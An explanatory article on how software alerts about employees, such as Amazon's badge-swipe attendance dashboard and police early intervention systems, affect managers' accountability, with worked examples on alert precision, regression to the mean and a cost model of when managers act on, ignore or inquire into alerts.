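# How algorithmic alerts about employees change managers' accountability and their relationships with staff

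## What is an algorithmic alert about an employee, and what does it ask of a manager?

An algorithmic alert about an employee is a message from software telling a manager that the employee has crossed a threshold or been scored as a risk. The employee may have missed too many days, scanned too few parcels, braked hard too often, drawn several complaints or come to resemble colleagues who later resigned. The data come from door badges, warehouse scanners, vehicle sensors, personnel files and staff surveys. Alerts are part of algorithmic management, which is the use of software to instruct, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, wholly or partly in place of managers. Many alerts, such as a spreadsheet cell that turns red at an employee's fourth absence, involve no artificial intelligence.

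A manager who receives an alert still has to judge whether it is right and decide what to do about the employee. This can be awkward, because alerts are often wrong and the manager may have to explain acting on a wrong one or ignoring a correct one.

### From a record to a decision

Carmarthenshire County Council's *Sickness Absence Flowchart Trigger Points & Review Procedures*, a Welsh local authority's guide for its managers, gives a simple example of an alert, based on the dates each employee was off sick. Three absences, or ten working days, within a rolling twelve months lead to an "employee support meeting". Four absences, or three normal working weeks, bring the employee to a formal trigger. The council thus gives more weight to the number of absences than to the days missed. An employee with three one-day colds reaches the support meeting after three days off, while a colleague with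 a single nine-day illness does not reach it.

A threshold rule raises an alert when a count or measure, such as an employee's absences, passes a fixed value. A manager who doubts the alert can recount the absences. A predictive score is a statistical estimate of how likely an employee is to do something, such as quit or have a crash. An analyst derives it from the records of past employees who did and did not do so. The employer then picks a cut-off, and the software sends an alert about everyone above it. The manager can't check this alert by recounting. The employee may not have done anything yet, and the manager may not know which facts raised the score.

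A manager who receives an alert can ignore it, act on it or inquire further. A manager who ignores an alert may have considered it and set it aside (an override) or may never have opened it, and nobody can tell which afterwards without a written reason. Acting on the alert without checking it against other evidence is deference. Inquiry means looking at the underlying record, asking the employee, or both, and it can end in action or in an override.

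Some employers limit how managers can respond to an alert. Acas, the public body that advises British employers and workers on employment relations, tells employers that reaching an absence "review point" should start a review and should not automatically trigger disciplinary action, because people who see the system as a punishment may come back to work while still unwell to stay under the limit. ESNEFT, a hospital trust in the east of England, has a required follow-up, which is a rule that a manager must take a stated step after an alert. Its managers cannot move to a formal meeting about absence unless they have already held meaningful return-to-work discussions.

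### The main kinds of alert

Attendance alerts are probably the most familiar kind, and many employers collect the data for them. In a 2024 and 2025 survey of more than 70,000 EU workers, reported in Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*, 37% said their employer tracked their working hours and 36% said it monitored when they came and went.

Output and idle-time alerts concern the pace of work. *Employee monitoring*, a notice from the French data protection authority (CNIL), describes an indicator in Amazon's French warehouses that signalled when a worker's scanner had been inactive for ten minutes or more.

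In vehicles, sensors and cameras record speeding, hard braking and signs of drowsiness, and software counts these events or turns them into a crash-risk score. The events need interpreting, since a driver may brake hard because they drove badly or because someone else did.

Misconduct alerts are usually based on the number of complaints or incidents, such as three complaints in 90 days. The longest discussion of them concerns police early intervention systems, which alert supervisors to officers whose record suggests a risk of misconduct or distress. Newer tools track more minor conduct. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes a chatbot in Burger King staff's headsets that tracks whether cashiers neglect to say please and thank you. This tracking produces an alert, as the term is used here, only if a manager receives a message about a particular cashier.

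An employee flagged as likely to quit has broken no rule, and the employer has an interest in keeping them, so the sensible response might be to talk with them about pay or prospects. But the same alert could also lead a manager to pass them over for a project, on the assumption that they will soon leave.

Wellbeing alerts are based on overtime, fatigue measures or survey answers. The manager who receives one may have set the workload that caused the strain, so looking into the employee's situation partly means examining the manager's own decisions.

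### Amazon's office-attendance dashboard

In December 2025 Amazon began giving managers of its corporate staff an expanded dashboard built on badge swipes. Business Insider obtained the internal document that describes it, and other outlets reported the contents. The software applies threshold rules to a rolling eight-week period and refreshes daily. Newser's *Amazon Is Turning Its Workers Into 'Badgers'* (2026) gives the three categories:

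- "Low-Time Badgers" have a median time in the office below four hours a day over the eight weeks.
- "Zero Badgers" have not entered any Amazon building in that time.
- "Unassigned Building Badgers" go to a building other than their own more than half the time.

The system does not cover warehouse workers or contractors. Amazon expects most of its corporate employees in the office five days a week, but none of the three rules directly measures whether they meet that requirement. An employee who works three eight-hour days in the office and two days at home gets no label, despite missing two-fifths of the required days, because their median is eight hours even if the days at home count as zero. Someone who swipes in once in eight weeks is not a Zero Badger, though they may well be a Low-Time Badger. The rules pick out extreme cases, which fits Amazon's stated purpose of finding people "significantly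 outside" its expectations.

The document leaves the response to the manager. Amazon tells managers to "apply judgment" before any formal disciplinary step. According to Antena 3's *Amazon le oferă managerilor o nouă modalitate de a „vedea” angajații*, a Romanian account of the document, Amazon also expects them to build collaboration by dealing with their teams directly, not merely by watching badge use from a distance. A company spokesperson described the tool as a way to identify who "may need support" in working from the office. Managers can therefore use the same label for two different purposes, supporting an employee or disciplining one.

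To make this kind of judgment, a manager needs information that swipes don't contain. For example, an employee on eight weeks of medical leave will have no swipes for that period, and the swipe data won't show why. Peter Sherer, a professor of human resources interviewed for Canadian HR Reporter's *How far is too far?*, argued that employers have to consider people whose disabilities or immune conditions make it hard to get to an office.

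Amazon has changed how much judgment it leaves to managers more than once. In 2023 it moved from anonymous totals to individual records. In July 2024 the company said it was "starting to speak directly" with people who had not regularly spent meaningful time in the office, and Fortune (2024) reported that some teams had to stay at least two hours for a visit to count, and others six. By January 2025 Amazon had loosened the earlier labels, left out hours and given managers a basic table of days, including sick days and leave, to "guide conversations", according to HR Grapevine's *Amazon has a new 'badge data' strategy for monitoring employee office attendance* (2025). The December 2025 version restored both hours and firm categories. Amazon says most of the data was already available and that it has only made the tool more consistent. Managers no longer have to request the figures from human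 resources, as The Hans India's *Amazon’s New Office-Tracking Tool Brings RTO Compliance Under the Microscope* notes.

Employees may object to being measured even when they comply with the rules. Hindustan Times' *Amazon employee says company tracks office hours, calls it ‘infantalizing’* quotes a Business Insider interview with a worker at the Seattle headquarters who aims to be in the office from 8:30 to 2:30 on most days. Those six hours are well above the four-hour threshold, but the worker still called the discovery that Amazon tracks office hours "a gut punch" and took it as a sign of distrust.

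### How often an alert is wrong

A false alert suggests a problem that the employee does not have. An alert based on attendance data can be false because the record is wrong. In August 2023 Amazon emailed employees to tell them they were not meeting its attendance requirement, then three days a week, but some recipients said they had been coming in as asked. Confino (2023), in *Amazon’s RTO saga continues as employees get an email scolding them*, reported that the company attributed the error to an oversight. An alert can also be false when the record is accurate but its implication is wrong, as when a manager mistakes the absence of the employee on medical leave for defiance.

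Even a fairly good system produces mostly false alerts when the problem is rare. Suppose that 20 of an employer's 1,000 staff are at serious risk of a crash. The software correctly flags 16 of the 20, or 80%, but also wrongly flags 98 of the other 980, or 10%. Managers therefore receive 114 alerts, of which 16 are correct. The system's precision, meaning the share of its alerts that are correct, is 16/114, or about 14%.

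The result surprises people because the system sounds accurate: it is right about four-fifths of those with the problem and nine-tenths of those without it. But there are 49 times as many people without the problem, and a tenth of a large group outnumbers four-fifths of a small one. In general, if a share *p* of staff have the problem, the software catches a share *s* of them and it wrongly marks a share *f* of everyone else, then

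precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Keeping the software exactly as it is (*s* = 80%, *f* = 10%) and changing only how common the problem is gives the following.

| Staff with the problem, per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Total alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 107 | 7% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 114 | 14% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
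| 200 | 160 | 80 | 240 | 67% |

More than half of alerts are correct only when more than about 111 in every 1,000 staff have the problem. A vendor's accuracy figure from one workplace may therefore be a poor guide to another. Alerts can also become less reliable as a policy succeeds. When an employer first demands office attendance and many people stay away without good reason, most alerts will be correct. Once nearly everyone complies, a larger share of alerts will result from leave, illness or a faulty badge reader.

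An alert with 14% precision is still informative, because it should raise the manager's estimate of the chance of a problem from 2% to 14%. Among the 886 employees without an alert, only four have the problem, fewer than one in 200. The manager therefore has reason to ask a question about an employee with an alert, but these numbers alone are far from enough to justify a penalty.

The employer can raise the cut-off to get fewer false alerts, but the system will then miss more real cases. Suppose a stricter setting wrongly marks 20 people instead of 98 but catches only 12 of the 20 people who have the problem. Precision rises to 12/32, or about 38%, and the number of missed cases doubles from four to eight. The better setting depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alert, which is different for a crash than for a short day in the office.

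Individual managers can't easily tell how often the alerts are wrong. If the 1,000 staff work in teams of ten, each of the 100 managers receives on average about one alert, and only 16 of the 114 alerts are correct. A manager who follows up a single alert and finds nothing learns very little about the system's precision. Someone has to gather the results of many inquiries to see it, and managers have to write those results down.

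### Who has to explain what to whom

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the loose sense in which people often use the word, to mean openness or good conduct in general. The forum can be a court, a parliament or a single person, such as a superior. Bovens wrote about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition also suits the workplace well.

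Several points in his account matter for alerts. The obligation may be informal. Consequences must be possible, even if they are never imposed, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. Someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot enforce a finding and relies on others who can. Transparency alone is not accountability, because information can be open to everyone without anyone in particular examining it. By that test, letting employees and managers see the same badge data does not make anyone answerable until someone has the standing to ask about it.

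Bovens also treats accountability as happening after the fact. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* makes the same point about cases where the forum monitors the actor continuously, since the actor still gives an account later. Daily badge data let a manager see an employee's conduct sooner, but the employee can explain it only afterward.

An alert affects three such relationships. The first is the employee's accountability to the manager for attendance, output or driving. Ordinarily the employee would begin by informing the manager, but here the manager already has the data and the employee can add the explanation. If the manager issues a warning based on the label alone, the employee faces the consequence without a chance to explain.

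The manager is in turn accountable to superiors for the response. An alert changes this relationship by creating evidence of what the manager could have known. When Amazon's managers had to request attendance figures, one who never asked could plausibly claim ignorance. That claim is weaker when the manager can easily open the figures and the human resources department can see them too. Yet the instruction to apply judgment does not by itself oblige a manager to explain the resulting decision to anyone. A superior has to ask for an explanation, and the manager needs to have reasons to give.

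Managers are also accountable to the employee, who may want to know why a few weeks of swipes led to a formal meeting. This accountability is usually the weakest of the three, because employees can question their manager but can seldom impose consequences themselves. For that they depend on a grievance procedure, a union or a court.

These obligations can conflict. A manager who acts on every alert can easily defend this to superiors by saying they followed the system, but will find it hard to justify to an employee whom the system wrongly flagged. A manager who quietly disregards an alert about a good worker will find that decision hard to defend to superiors, especially if the alert later proves correct.

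### What managers themselves report

The broadest evidence on how managers see such tools comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. For the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), researchers asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States whether their firms provided any of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The results, in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, differ sharply by country.

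| Country | Firms with at least one tool |
|---|---|
| United States | 90% |
| France | 81% |
| Germany | 78% |
| Spain | 78% |
| Italy | 76% |
| Japan | 40% |

The gap between countries is wider for tools that more closely resemble alerts. Among American firms, 90% had tools for monitoring workers, compared with 67% in the four European countries and 32% in Japan. For tools that evaluate workers, the figures were 90%, 35% and 11%. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports that 55% of American firms monitored workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan (*New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, 2025). Across all six countries, 14% of firms had tools for sanctioning poor performance and 23% had tools for rewarding good performance.

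The OECD's headline rates are high partly because its definition is broad, covering software that allocates shifts and software that collects data about workers without processing it. Other surveys find lower rates. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, cites a 2024 survey in which only 14.5% of enterprises used algorithmic management, and warns that the surveys differ in their respondents and questions. The OECD's figures show that the means of producing alerts are common, but not that most managers receive them.

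Of the managers who used the tools, 60% thought their own decisions had improved. They credited more information, greater speed and more autonomy. Nearly two-thirds also reported at least one problem. The most common, reported by 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Another 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and the same share said workers' physical and mental health was inadequately protected. Accountability was still unclear to some even though nearly 90% of managers said their firms had some measure to govern the tools, most often guidelines.

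These findings are managers' perceptions. The researchers did not compare decisions made with and without the tools, so the 60% figure cannot show that decisions improved, and people are not neutral judges of their own decisions. The 28% figure does not measure how often firms failed to establish who was responsible for an error. Both figures cover the full range of tools, so a manager thinking of scheduling software counts the same as one thinking of absence alerts.

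## What do supervisors do with the alerts they receive?

The managers in the OECD survey gave their opinions of monitoring tools but did not describe how they responded to particular alerts. American police departments keep better records of this than most employers, because many require a supervisor to document the response to each alert. Their early intervention systems are also old enough that researchers have followed officers for years after an alert. Most of these systems use threshold rules rather than predictive scores. In the department with the most detailed published figures, supervisors usually spoke to the officer but took formal action after fewer than 3% of alerts.

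### How police departments came to use alerts

Early intervention systems for police are based on the observation that a small share of officers accounts for a large share of complaints and uses of force. In 1991 a commission investigating the Los Angeles police drew attention to 44 "problem officers". Worden, McLean and colleagues (2018), in *Police Early Intervention Systems*, point out that many warning signs give a department no grounds for discipline. For example, investigators may have been unable to uphold a complaint, or an officer may have used force often but always within policy. The systems therefore offer retraining, counselling or other help, and are meant to operate separately from discipline.

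The US Commission on Civil Rights recommended in 1981 that every police department adopt such a system, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs. In 1997 the Department of Justice required one in Pittsburgh, under a court-enforced agreement that followed its first investigation into a pattern of police misconduct. Many later agreements also required one.

In 1998 and 1999, about a quarter of local law enforcement agencies serving at least 50,000 people had an early intervention system, and by 2007 the share was 40%. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Early Intervention Systems* (2021) reports that in 2016 only 12.4% of all American law enforcement agencies had one, but 69.3% of police departments with at least 100 officers did, as did 80.5% of those with at least 500.

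Some departments have a system only on paper. In 2014 Worden and colleagues surveyed agencies that had reported a system seven years earlier, and 31 of the 274 that replied did not have one. Several had answered the earlier survey wrongly. Others had never put their system into practice or had since dropped it, and one respondent said the system "faded into obscurity".

### From the alert to the memo

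The National Policing Institute (2019) reproduces an accreditation standard that requires departments with an early intervention system to put the thresholds, supervisors' responsibilities and available remedies in writing, and to evaluate the system every year.

In most departments, crossing a threshold leads to a review of the officer's record for a pattern of poor conduct. Of the 243 agencies with a system in the 2014 survey, 156 provided for such a review. The officer's immediate supervisor conducted it in 42% of those 156 agencies, and internal affairs, the unit that investigates officers, did so in 21%. Thresholds varied widely. Eight agencies issued an alert after three citizen complaints in three months, and 51 did so after three in twelve months.

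A large metropolitan department in the southwestern United States used the following rules between 2014 and 2020.

| What the software counted | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Uses of force | 6 in 90 days |
| Citizen complaints | 3 in 90 days |
| Internal complaints | 2 in 90 days |
| Complaints alleging racial profiling | 2 in 90 days |
| Disciplinary actions | 2 in 90 days |
| Unconfirmed sick leave | 32 hours in 90 days |
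| Missed court appearances | 2 in 6 months |
| Vehicle accidents that were the officer's fault | 2 in 1 year |
| Vehicle pursuits | 2 in 1 year |

The department also had a rule that any five of these events in six months triggered an alert. It raised the number to seven because these alerts duplicated others, and then abolished the rule in 2016.

An alert in this department set off a required follow-up for the officer's sergeant:

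1. Review the incidents behind the alert and any other relevant records.
2. Meet the officer and ask about personal or work-related stress.
3. Decide whether the officer needs formal action, such as coaching, a referral to support services, training or reassignment.
4. Write a memo giving the decision and the reasons for it, and send it up the chain of command.

A sergeant who chose formal action also had to monitor the officer and report progress to the division commander. In mid-2017 the department stopped requiring sergeants to summarise every incident in the memo, though it still recommended doing so, and made the question about stress compulsory.

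The memo lets superiors question the sergeant's reasoning, which is the kind of relationship Bovens calls accountability. The memo creates that relationship only if a superior reads it critically.

### What the sergeants did

Over the seven years, the software issued 579 alerts about 256 officers, or about two-fifths of the 647 officers it covered. Some officers had a single alert and at least one had twelve. The department had 112 sergeants who could have handled the alerts, an average of about five each, so few sergeants can have had much practice.

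Researchers obtained usable memos for 553 of the alerts. The sergeants had decided on formal action in 16 of them, or 2.89%.

Sergeants often took informal steps, however. According to the memos on the first alert each of the 256 officers received in the period, the sergeant had met or spoken with the officer in 80% of cases. Half of the memos summarised the individual incidents. Sergeants had asked directly about stress in 32% of cases and dealt with it indirectly in another 28%, for instance by noting that they had found no sign of it. The remaining 39% of memos did not mention stress, but this did not always break the rules, since half of the first alerts date from 2014 and 2015, before the question became compulsory.

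Sergeants differed in how closely they followed the procedure. *Early Intervention Systems* (2022), a dissertation based on the department's memos, links the steps a sergeant took to the sergeant's race and length of service and to the type of alert. Longer-serving sergeants were less likely to meet the officer or ask about stress, possibly because they felt that their everyday supervision was enough.

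Of the 256 officers, 124 later received another alert, 58 of them within six months and 112 within two years. Use of force accounted for 38% of first alerts and unconfirmed sick leave for 29%. The odds of another alert were about a third as high after a first alert for sick leave as after one for force, and about a quarter as high after one for vehicle accidents. Officers may find it easier to change their attendance and driving than to avoid violent encounters, or they may already have been facing discipline for the absences and accidents. The findings on absence and driving are probably the most applicable to other employers, many of which issue similar alerts.

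Officers were no less likely to receive another alert when their sergeant had followed more of the required steps, but the evidence is too weak to show that the procedure was useless. The odds of another alert were 1.10 times as high when the sergeant had met or spoken with the officer, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 2.9. The data are therefore compatible with meetings having any effect from more than halving the odds to nearly tripling them. Sergeants may also have taken more trouble over the officers who worried them most, which would make meetings look less effective than they were. And a second alert does not prove that the first response failed, because an officer who stays in a violent district may keep crossing the threshold while acting properly.

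The researchers also interviewed 21 supervisors in the department about why the system worked or failed. The supervisors thought its success depended on how the department had designed and introduced it, how supervisors reviewed the alerts, and whether anyone properly oversaw those reviews.

Worden and colleagues heard similar views in 62 interviews at six other agencies, with people ranging from field supervisors to executives. Many said that if their agency trained supervisors at all, it taught them how to use the software but not what it was for or how to recognise a pattern of conduct. Some supervisors first learned that the system existed when they studied for promotion.

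### Why formal action is so rare

Other departments report similarly low rates of action. In Denver, officers reached the review thresholds 232 times over nearly three years from 2009. A board reviewed each case and required a formal improvement plan in only two. In Los Angeles, supervisors and their superiors closed 70% of 748 alerts without action over four months in 2012 and 2013, saying they had found no risky pattern. The Los Angeles figure looks less extreme partly because the department counted more responses as action, including informal meetings and commendations.

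One explanation is that most of the alerts were false. A count of complaints or uses of force reflects both where an officer works and how they behave. People in the six agencies complained that alerts flagged good, active officers on busy shifts and missed less active officers with real problems. Some departments try to correct for this by comparing officers with their peers or dividing uses of force by arrests. But even officers in the same precinct and on the same shift can face different risks, depending on their beat.

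The low rate of action does not show that the alerts were false. Worden and colleagues classify an alert as false when the reviewer finds no pattern that warrants intervention, so an alert that a reviewer wrongly dismisses is also counted as false. A better test is whether officers with alerts go on to have more problems than others. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System* (2026) applies a test of this kind to more than 2,000 officers in Phoenix between 2016 and 2020. None of the department's indicators and thresholds had a predictive validity above 4%. This means the rules were poor at identifying the officers who would later cause trouble, though the figure is not necessarily the share of alerts that were correct.

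Supervisors may also have helped officers in ways that a count of formal actions leaves out. In the southwestern memos, for example, sergeants reported a conversation in four-fifths of first alerts. In Denver, the board informally notified the officer's commander in 84 cases, and in another 28 it notified both officer and commander and asked for an informal response. Some of the people Worden and colleagues interviewed valued even false alerts, because they gave a supervisor an "excuse" to ask how an officer was doing. The memos do not show how useful such conversations were, since a sergeant could truthfully report having spoken with the officer after a few words in a corridor or an hour going through the incidents.

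A less favourable explanation is that supervisors protect their officers. A sergeant works alongside the officer, depends on the officer's cooperation and may have approved of the conduct at the time. Some people in the six agencies preferred a more distant reviewer for this reason, while others thought the immediate supervisor was best placed to tell bad conduct from the ordinary results of police work. In Denver, a board made the decision and chose formal plans even less often, in under 1% of cases, which suggests that a sergeant's personal loyalty is not the whole explanation. But the board was made up of managers, union officials, officers and one citizen, so it was hardly independent of the police.

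Finally, the review may become routine paperwork. Formal action required the southwestern sergeants to do extra monitoring and reporting, while taking no further action required only a memo. Supervisors elsewhere complained that alerts kept them off the streets and made them talk repeatedly to officers they had already cleared, which some said damaged the officers' trust in them. Colleagues who disagreed argued that reviewing an officer's conduct is part of a supervisor's job and that alerts prompt those who would otherwise neglect it.

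All of these explanations could be true of different alerts, even within one department. The evidence for informal help is the most direct, because it is recorded in the memos, and the Phoenix results make it likely that many alerts are false. The evidence that supervisors protect officers or treat alerts as paperwork is weaker, since it comes mainly from what people in the agencies believe. A department could learn more by giving a sample of the same files to a second reviewer who does not know the officers. If that reviewer also found no pattern, false alerts would be the likelier explanation, but frequent disagreement would be a reason to suspect loyalty or haste.

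### Why a fall in complaints is weak evidence

Early evaluations reported large benefits even though supervisors take so little formal action. The Council on Criminal Justice lists four that compared complaints against the same officers before and after the intervention. Complaints fell by 67% in Minneapolis, by 62% in New Orleans, by 71.1% among 44 Australian officers and by 72.5% among 526 officers in New Zealand.

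Much of such a fall can occur without any intervention because of regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for an unusually high result to have a more ordinary one next time. Suppose a department has 1,000 officers who are all equally good at their jobs. Each receives an average of one complaint a year, and chance alone decides who gets none and who gets several. The department issues an alert about anyone with three or more complaints in a year and then does nothing. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random events of this kind, gives the following expected results.

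| Complaints per officer in year 1 | Officers | Their complaints in year 1 | Their complaints in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | 0 | 368 |
| 1 | 368 | 368 | 368 |
| 2 | 184 | 368 | 184 |
| 3 or more | 80 | 264 | 80 |
| All officers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The 80 officers with alerts drew 264 complaints in the first year, an average of 3.3 each. In the second year they draw 80, an average of one each, like everyone else. Their complaints have fallen by 70%, although nobody has spoken to them. The department's total has not changed, because officers who drew few complaints by chance in the first year draw more in the second.

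Real officers differ in how often they draw complaints, which makes the effect smaller. Suppose instead that 900 officers average half a complaint a year and the other 100 average three. The same rule now flags about 71 officers, 58 of them from the high-complaint group. With no intervention, their complaints still fall 36%, from about 281 to about 180. An evaluator who looked only at these officers would credit the system with preventing about 100 complaints. The evaluations used different thresholds and longer periods, so neither example shows how much of their results was due to chance. But both show that evaluators need a comparison group to interpret such a fall.

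The before-and-after figures have other problems. Officers tend to make fewer stops and arrests as they gain experience, and they may become better at avoiding conflict, so complaints against them decline over a career anyway. Departments also often introduce an early intervention system alongside other reforms. Minneapolis did so around the time it gained a new mayor, a new police chief and a civilian review authority. In New Orleans, 74 officers went through the programme, but the evaluators analysed only the 27 who had four full years of data and had not resigned or been dismissed. The results therefore exclude the officers who were dismissed for their conduct.

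Worden, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Intervention With Problem Officers*, addressed several of these problems by using a comparison group. They studied 118 officers whom a large northeastern department had selected for a four-day training course. They matched each one with an officer of the same sex, race and academy class who had a similar number of earlier complaints but had not taken the course. Complaints fell in both groups, but no more among the trained officers than among the others. The only difference the researchers found was that arrests declined somewhat more among the trained officers. The course may therefore have made officers less active without making them less likely to attract complaints.

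In their 2018 report, Worden and colleagues repeated the exercise in three departments, which they gave pseudonyms. The table shows average yearly complaints per officer in the two years before and the two years after the alert. The Chester figures are for citizen complaints.

| Department | Officers with intervention | Before | After | Matched officers, before | Matched officers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
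| Oriskany | 19 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Potsdam | 11 | 2.01 | 0.83 | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Chester | 19 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

In Oriskany, complaints fell by 56% among the officers who received an intervention and by 55% among the matched officers. In Potsdam and Chester, complaints fell further among the officers who received an intervention than among their matches. But the officers who received one had also started with more complaints, so regression to the mean would make their complaints fall further anyway. The groups were very small, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the interventions had no effect or, in Potsdam, a very small one, but with so few officers they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

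These results reflect the interventions that departments happened to provide, and an average can combine good responses to some officers with useless responses to others. A randomised trial of supervisory meetings in Seattle had more promising results, though it selected officers by a risk score rather than through a formal early intervention system.

### Newer evaluations and predictive scores

These systems are common in large departments, but there is still little research on them. The systematic review *Early intervention systems for police* covers only eight studies. The Phoenix evaluation of 2026, one of the larger additions, tested the thresholds and also whether the trend in problem behaviour across the department changed when the system began. It found no significant decrease. Because the thresholds picked out the wrong officers so often, this result tells us little about what good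 supervision of the right officers could achieve.

Researchers also disagree about what the alerts should detect. *Problem Officers and Problem Behavior* (Worden, Harris and colleagues, 2025) compares two definitions of problem behaviour with a third, which covers officers who cross a threshold and whom a reviewer then judges to need intervention. An alert can be false under one definition and correct under another, so the choice of definition affects any evaluation.

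Several developers have tried to improve the selection with predictive scores. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, data scientists trained a model on officers' histories, assignments and neighbourhoods. In tests on past data, the model correctly identified 12% more of the officers who went on to have an "adverse event", such as a crash or use of force that broke department policy, than the old threshold system. It also wrongly identified 32% fewer officers. The Council on Criminal Justice cites another study in which predictive models increased correct identifications by 75% and reduced false ones by 20%. The independent police monitor for the City of Madison, Wisconsin, has also argued for machine learning over the simple thresholds in commercial software.

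The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) used more than ten years of department data in its work on a predictive system with the Chicago police, which began in 2016. In a separate brief, *Understanding and Improving Early Intervention Systems*, the lab argues that many existing systems do not predict misconduct. Yet Greg Stoddard, a research director at the lab, concluded from the Chicago work that simple policies can be effective at very low cost. Departments may therefore be able to improve on their present thresholds without a complicated model.

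Better selection should reduce the number of false alerts supervisors receive, but these tests do not cover how supervisors respond to alerts. Worden and colleagues also question whether the Charlotte model predicts the right thing. It predicts single events, and an officer can be at high risk of those simply by meeting many members of the public. An officer with a pattern of rudeness or needless force that never quite breaks the rules might score lower.

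People still make the decisions in Charlotte. At least once a month, an administrator reviews the officers with the highest scores, usually the top 5%, and either dismisses each case or sends an alert to the officer's supervisor. The supervisor reviews the alert and passes a recommendation up the chain of command, much as the southwestern sergeants did. The supervisor also has to work out why the score is high. The Charlotte researchers found that past misconduct and answering calls about suicides and domestic violence all raised an officer's risk. An officer with a record of misconduct may need retraining or closer supervision, while one who has attended several suicides may need counselling or a change of duties.

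## When does a manager follow an alert, and when does a manager overrule it?

A supervisor's memo records one decision about one officer, so it can't show whether the supervisor would have decided differently if the alert had been more accurate or if headquarters had been stricter about ignored alerts. Researchers can vary these conditions in experiments, and several have done so with managers and recruiters. Participants often followed bad advice that they could have checked, but they were reluctant to use a low rating of someone they managed. Most of the experiments concerned job applicants and few involved alerts about existing staff, so the results apply only partly to such alerts.

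### A simple model of the choice

A manager can sensibly follow one alert and ignore another that is equally likely to be right. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate why.

Suppose an alert is right with probability *p*. Ignoring a correct alert costs the manager *M* (for "missed"), and acting on a false one costs the manager *F* (for "false"). These are the manager's own costs, such as blame, lost time or a resentful employee. Ignoring is a mistake only when the alert is right, so its expected cost is *pM*. Acting is a mistake only when the alert is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting is the cheaper choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

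*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

In the earlier crash example, alerts had 14% precision. If *F* = 1 and *M* = 4, the cut-off is 1/5, or 20%, so the manager ignores the alert. If *M* rises to 10, the cut-off falls to 1/11, or about 9%, so the manager acts on the alert even though it is no more accurate. *M* might rise like this when an employer starts logging ignored alerts and blaming managers for the ones that prove correct.

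The cut-off also depends on what the manager would do to the employee. Offering a driver a refresher course does little harm if the alert is false, so *F* is small and even a weak alert can justify the offer. Wrongly suspending the driver does more harm. If *F* = 20 and *M* = 10, the manager should be at least 67% sure before suspending the driver.

### When it pays to ask

The manager can also ask the employee, at a loss of *c* in time and awkwardness. If the answer reveals the truth, the manager acts on correct alerts, drops false ones and loses only *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if *c* is below both *pM* and (1 − *p*)*F*. The table applies this rule to four managers, who all receive alerts with 14% precision.

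| Manager's situation | *M* | *F* | Expected cost of ignoring | Expected cost of acting | Asking pays if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate blame for ignoring | 4 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Heavy blame for ignoring | 10 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| No cost for acting wrongly | 10 | 0 | 1.40 | 0 | never |
| No cost for ignoring wrongly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 | never |

A manager who faces no consequences for following a wrong alert, or none for ignoring a correct one, has no reason to check whether alerts are right. If superiors never question warnings based on the software, the manager can issue them without risk, and if nobody reviews ignored alerts, the manager can delete them all.

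Heavier blame for ignoring alerts encourages asking only up to a point. In the table, it raises the highest acceptable cost of asking from 0.56 to 0.86. Once *M* passes about 6, however, a manager who doesn't ask will act instead, and still heavier blame for ignoring alerts doesn't make acting less attractive. To encourage asking further, the employer would also have to penalize the manager more for wrongful action.

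The employee's losses count in this calculation only if someone holds the manager accountable for them. Suppose that *M* = 10 and *F* = 1, that asking carries a loss of 1, and that a wrongful warning causes the employee a further loss of 5. The manager acts without asking, because the expected loss from acting is 0.86, which is less than 1. If the employee's loss is included, the expected loss from acting rises to 0.86 × 6, or 5.16, and asking would have been far better.

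The model leaves out the fact that managers seldom know *p*, since each of them sees only a few alerts. It also leaves out the possibility that an employee's answer may not reveal the truth, since someone who is planning to resign has good reason to deny it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

In the model, a manager who acts on an alert without checking it may be making a sensible choice, at least selfishly. Psychologists are more interested in cases where people trust software too much or too little.

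Automation bias is the tendency to follow software's advice despite available information that the advice is wrong. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the person may have missed that information or failed to consider it. Automation bias differs from deference, which can be reasonable if the alert is very reliable or the action harmless. *Check the box!* (2023), which studies how to counter automation bias in screening job applicants, describes the bias as accepting a system's recommendation thoughtlessly.

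In the original experiments on algorithm aversion, people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still did better than the human alternative. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) contrasts this with algorithm appreciation, in which laypeople give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

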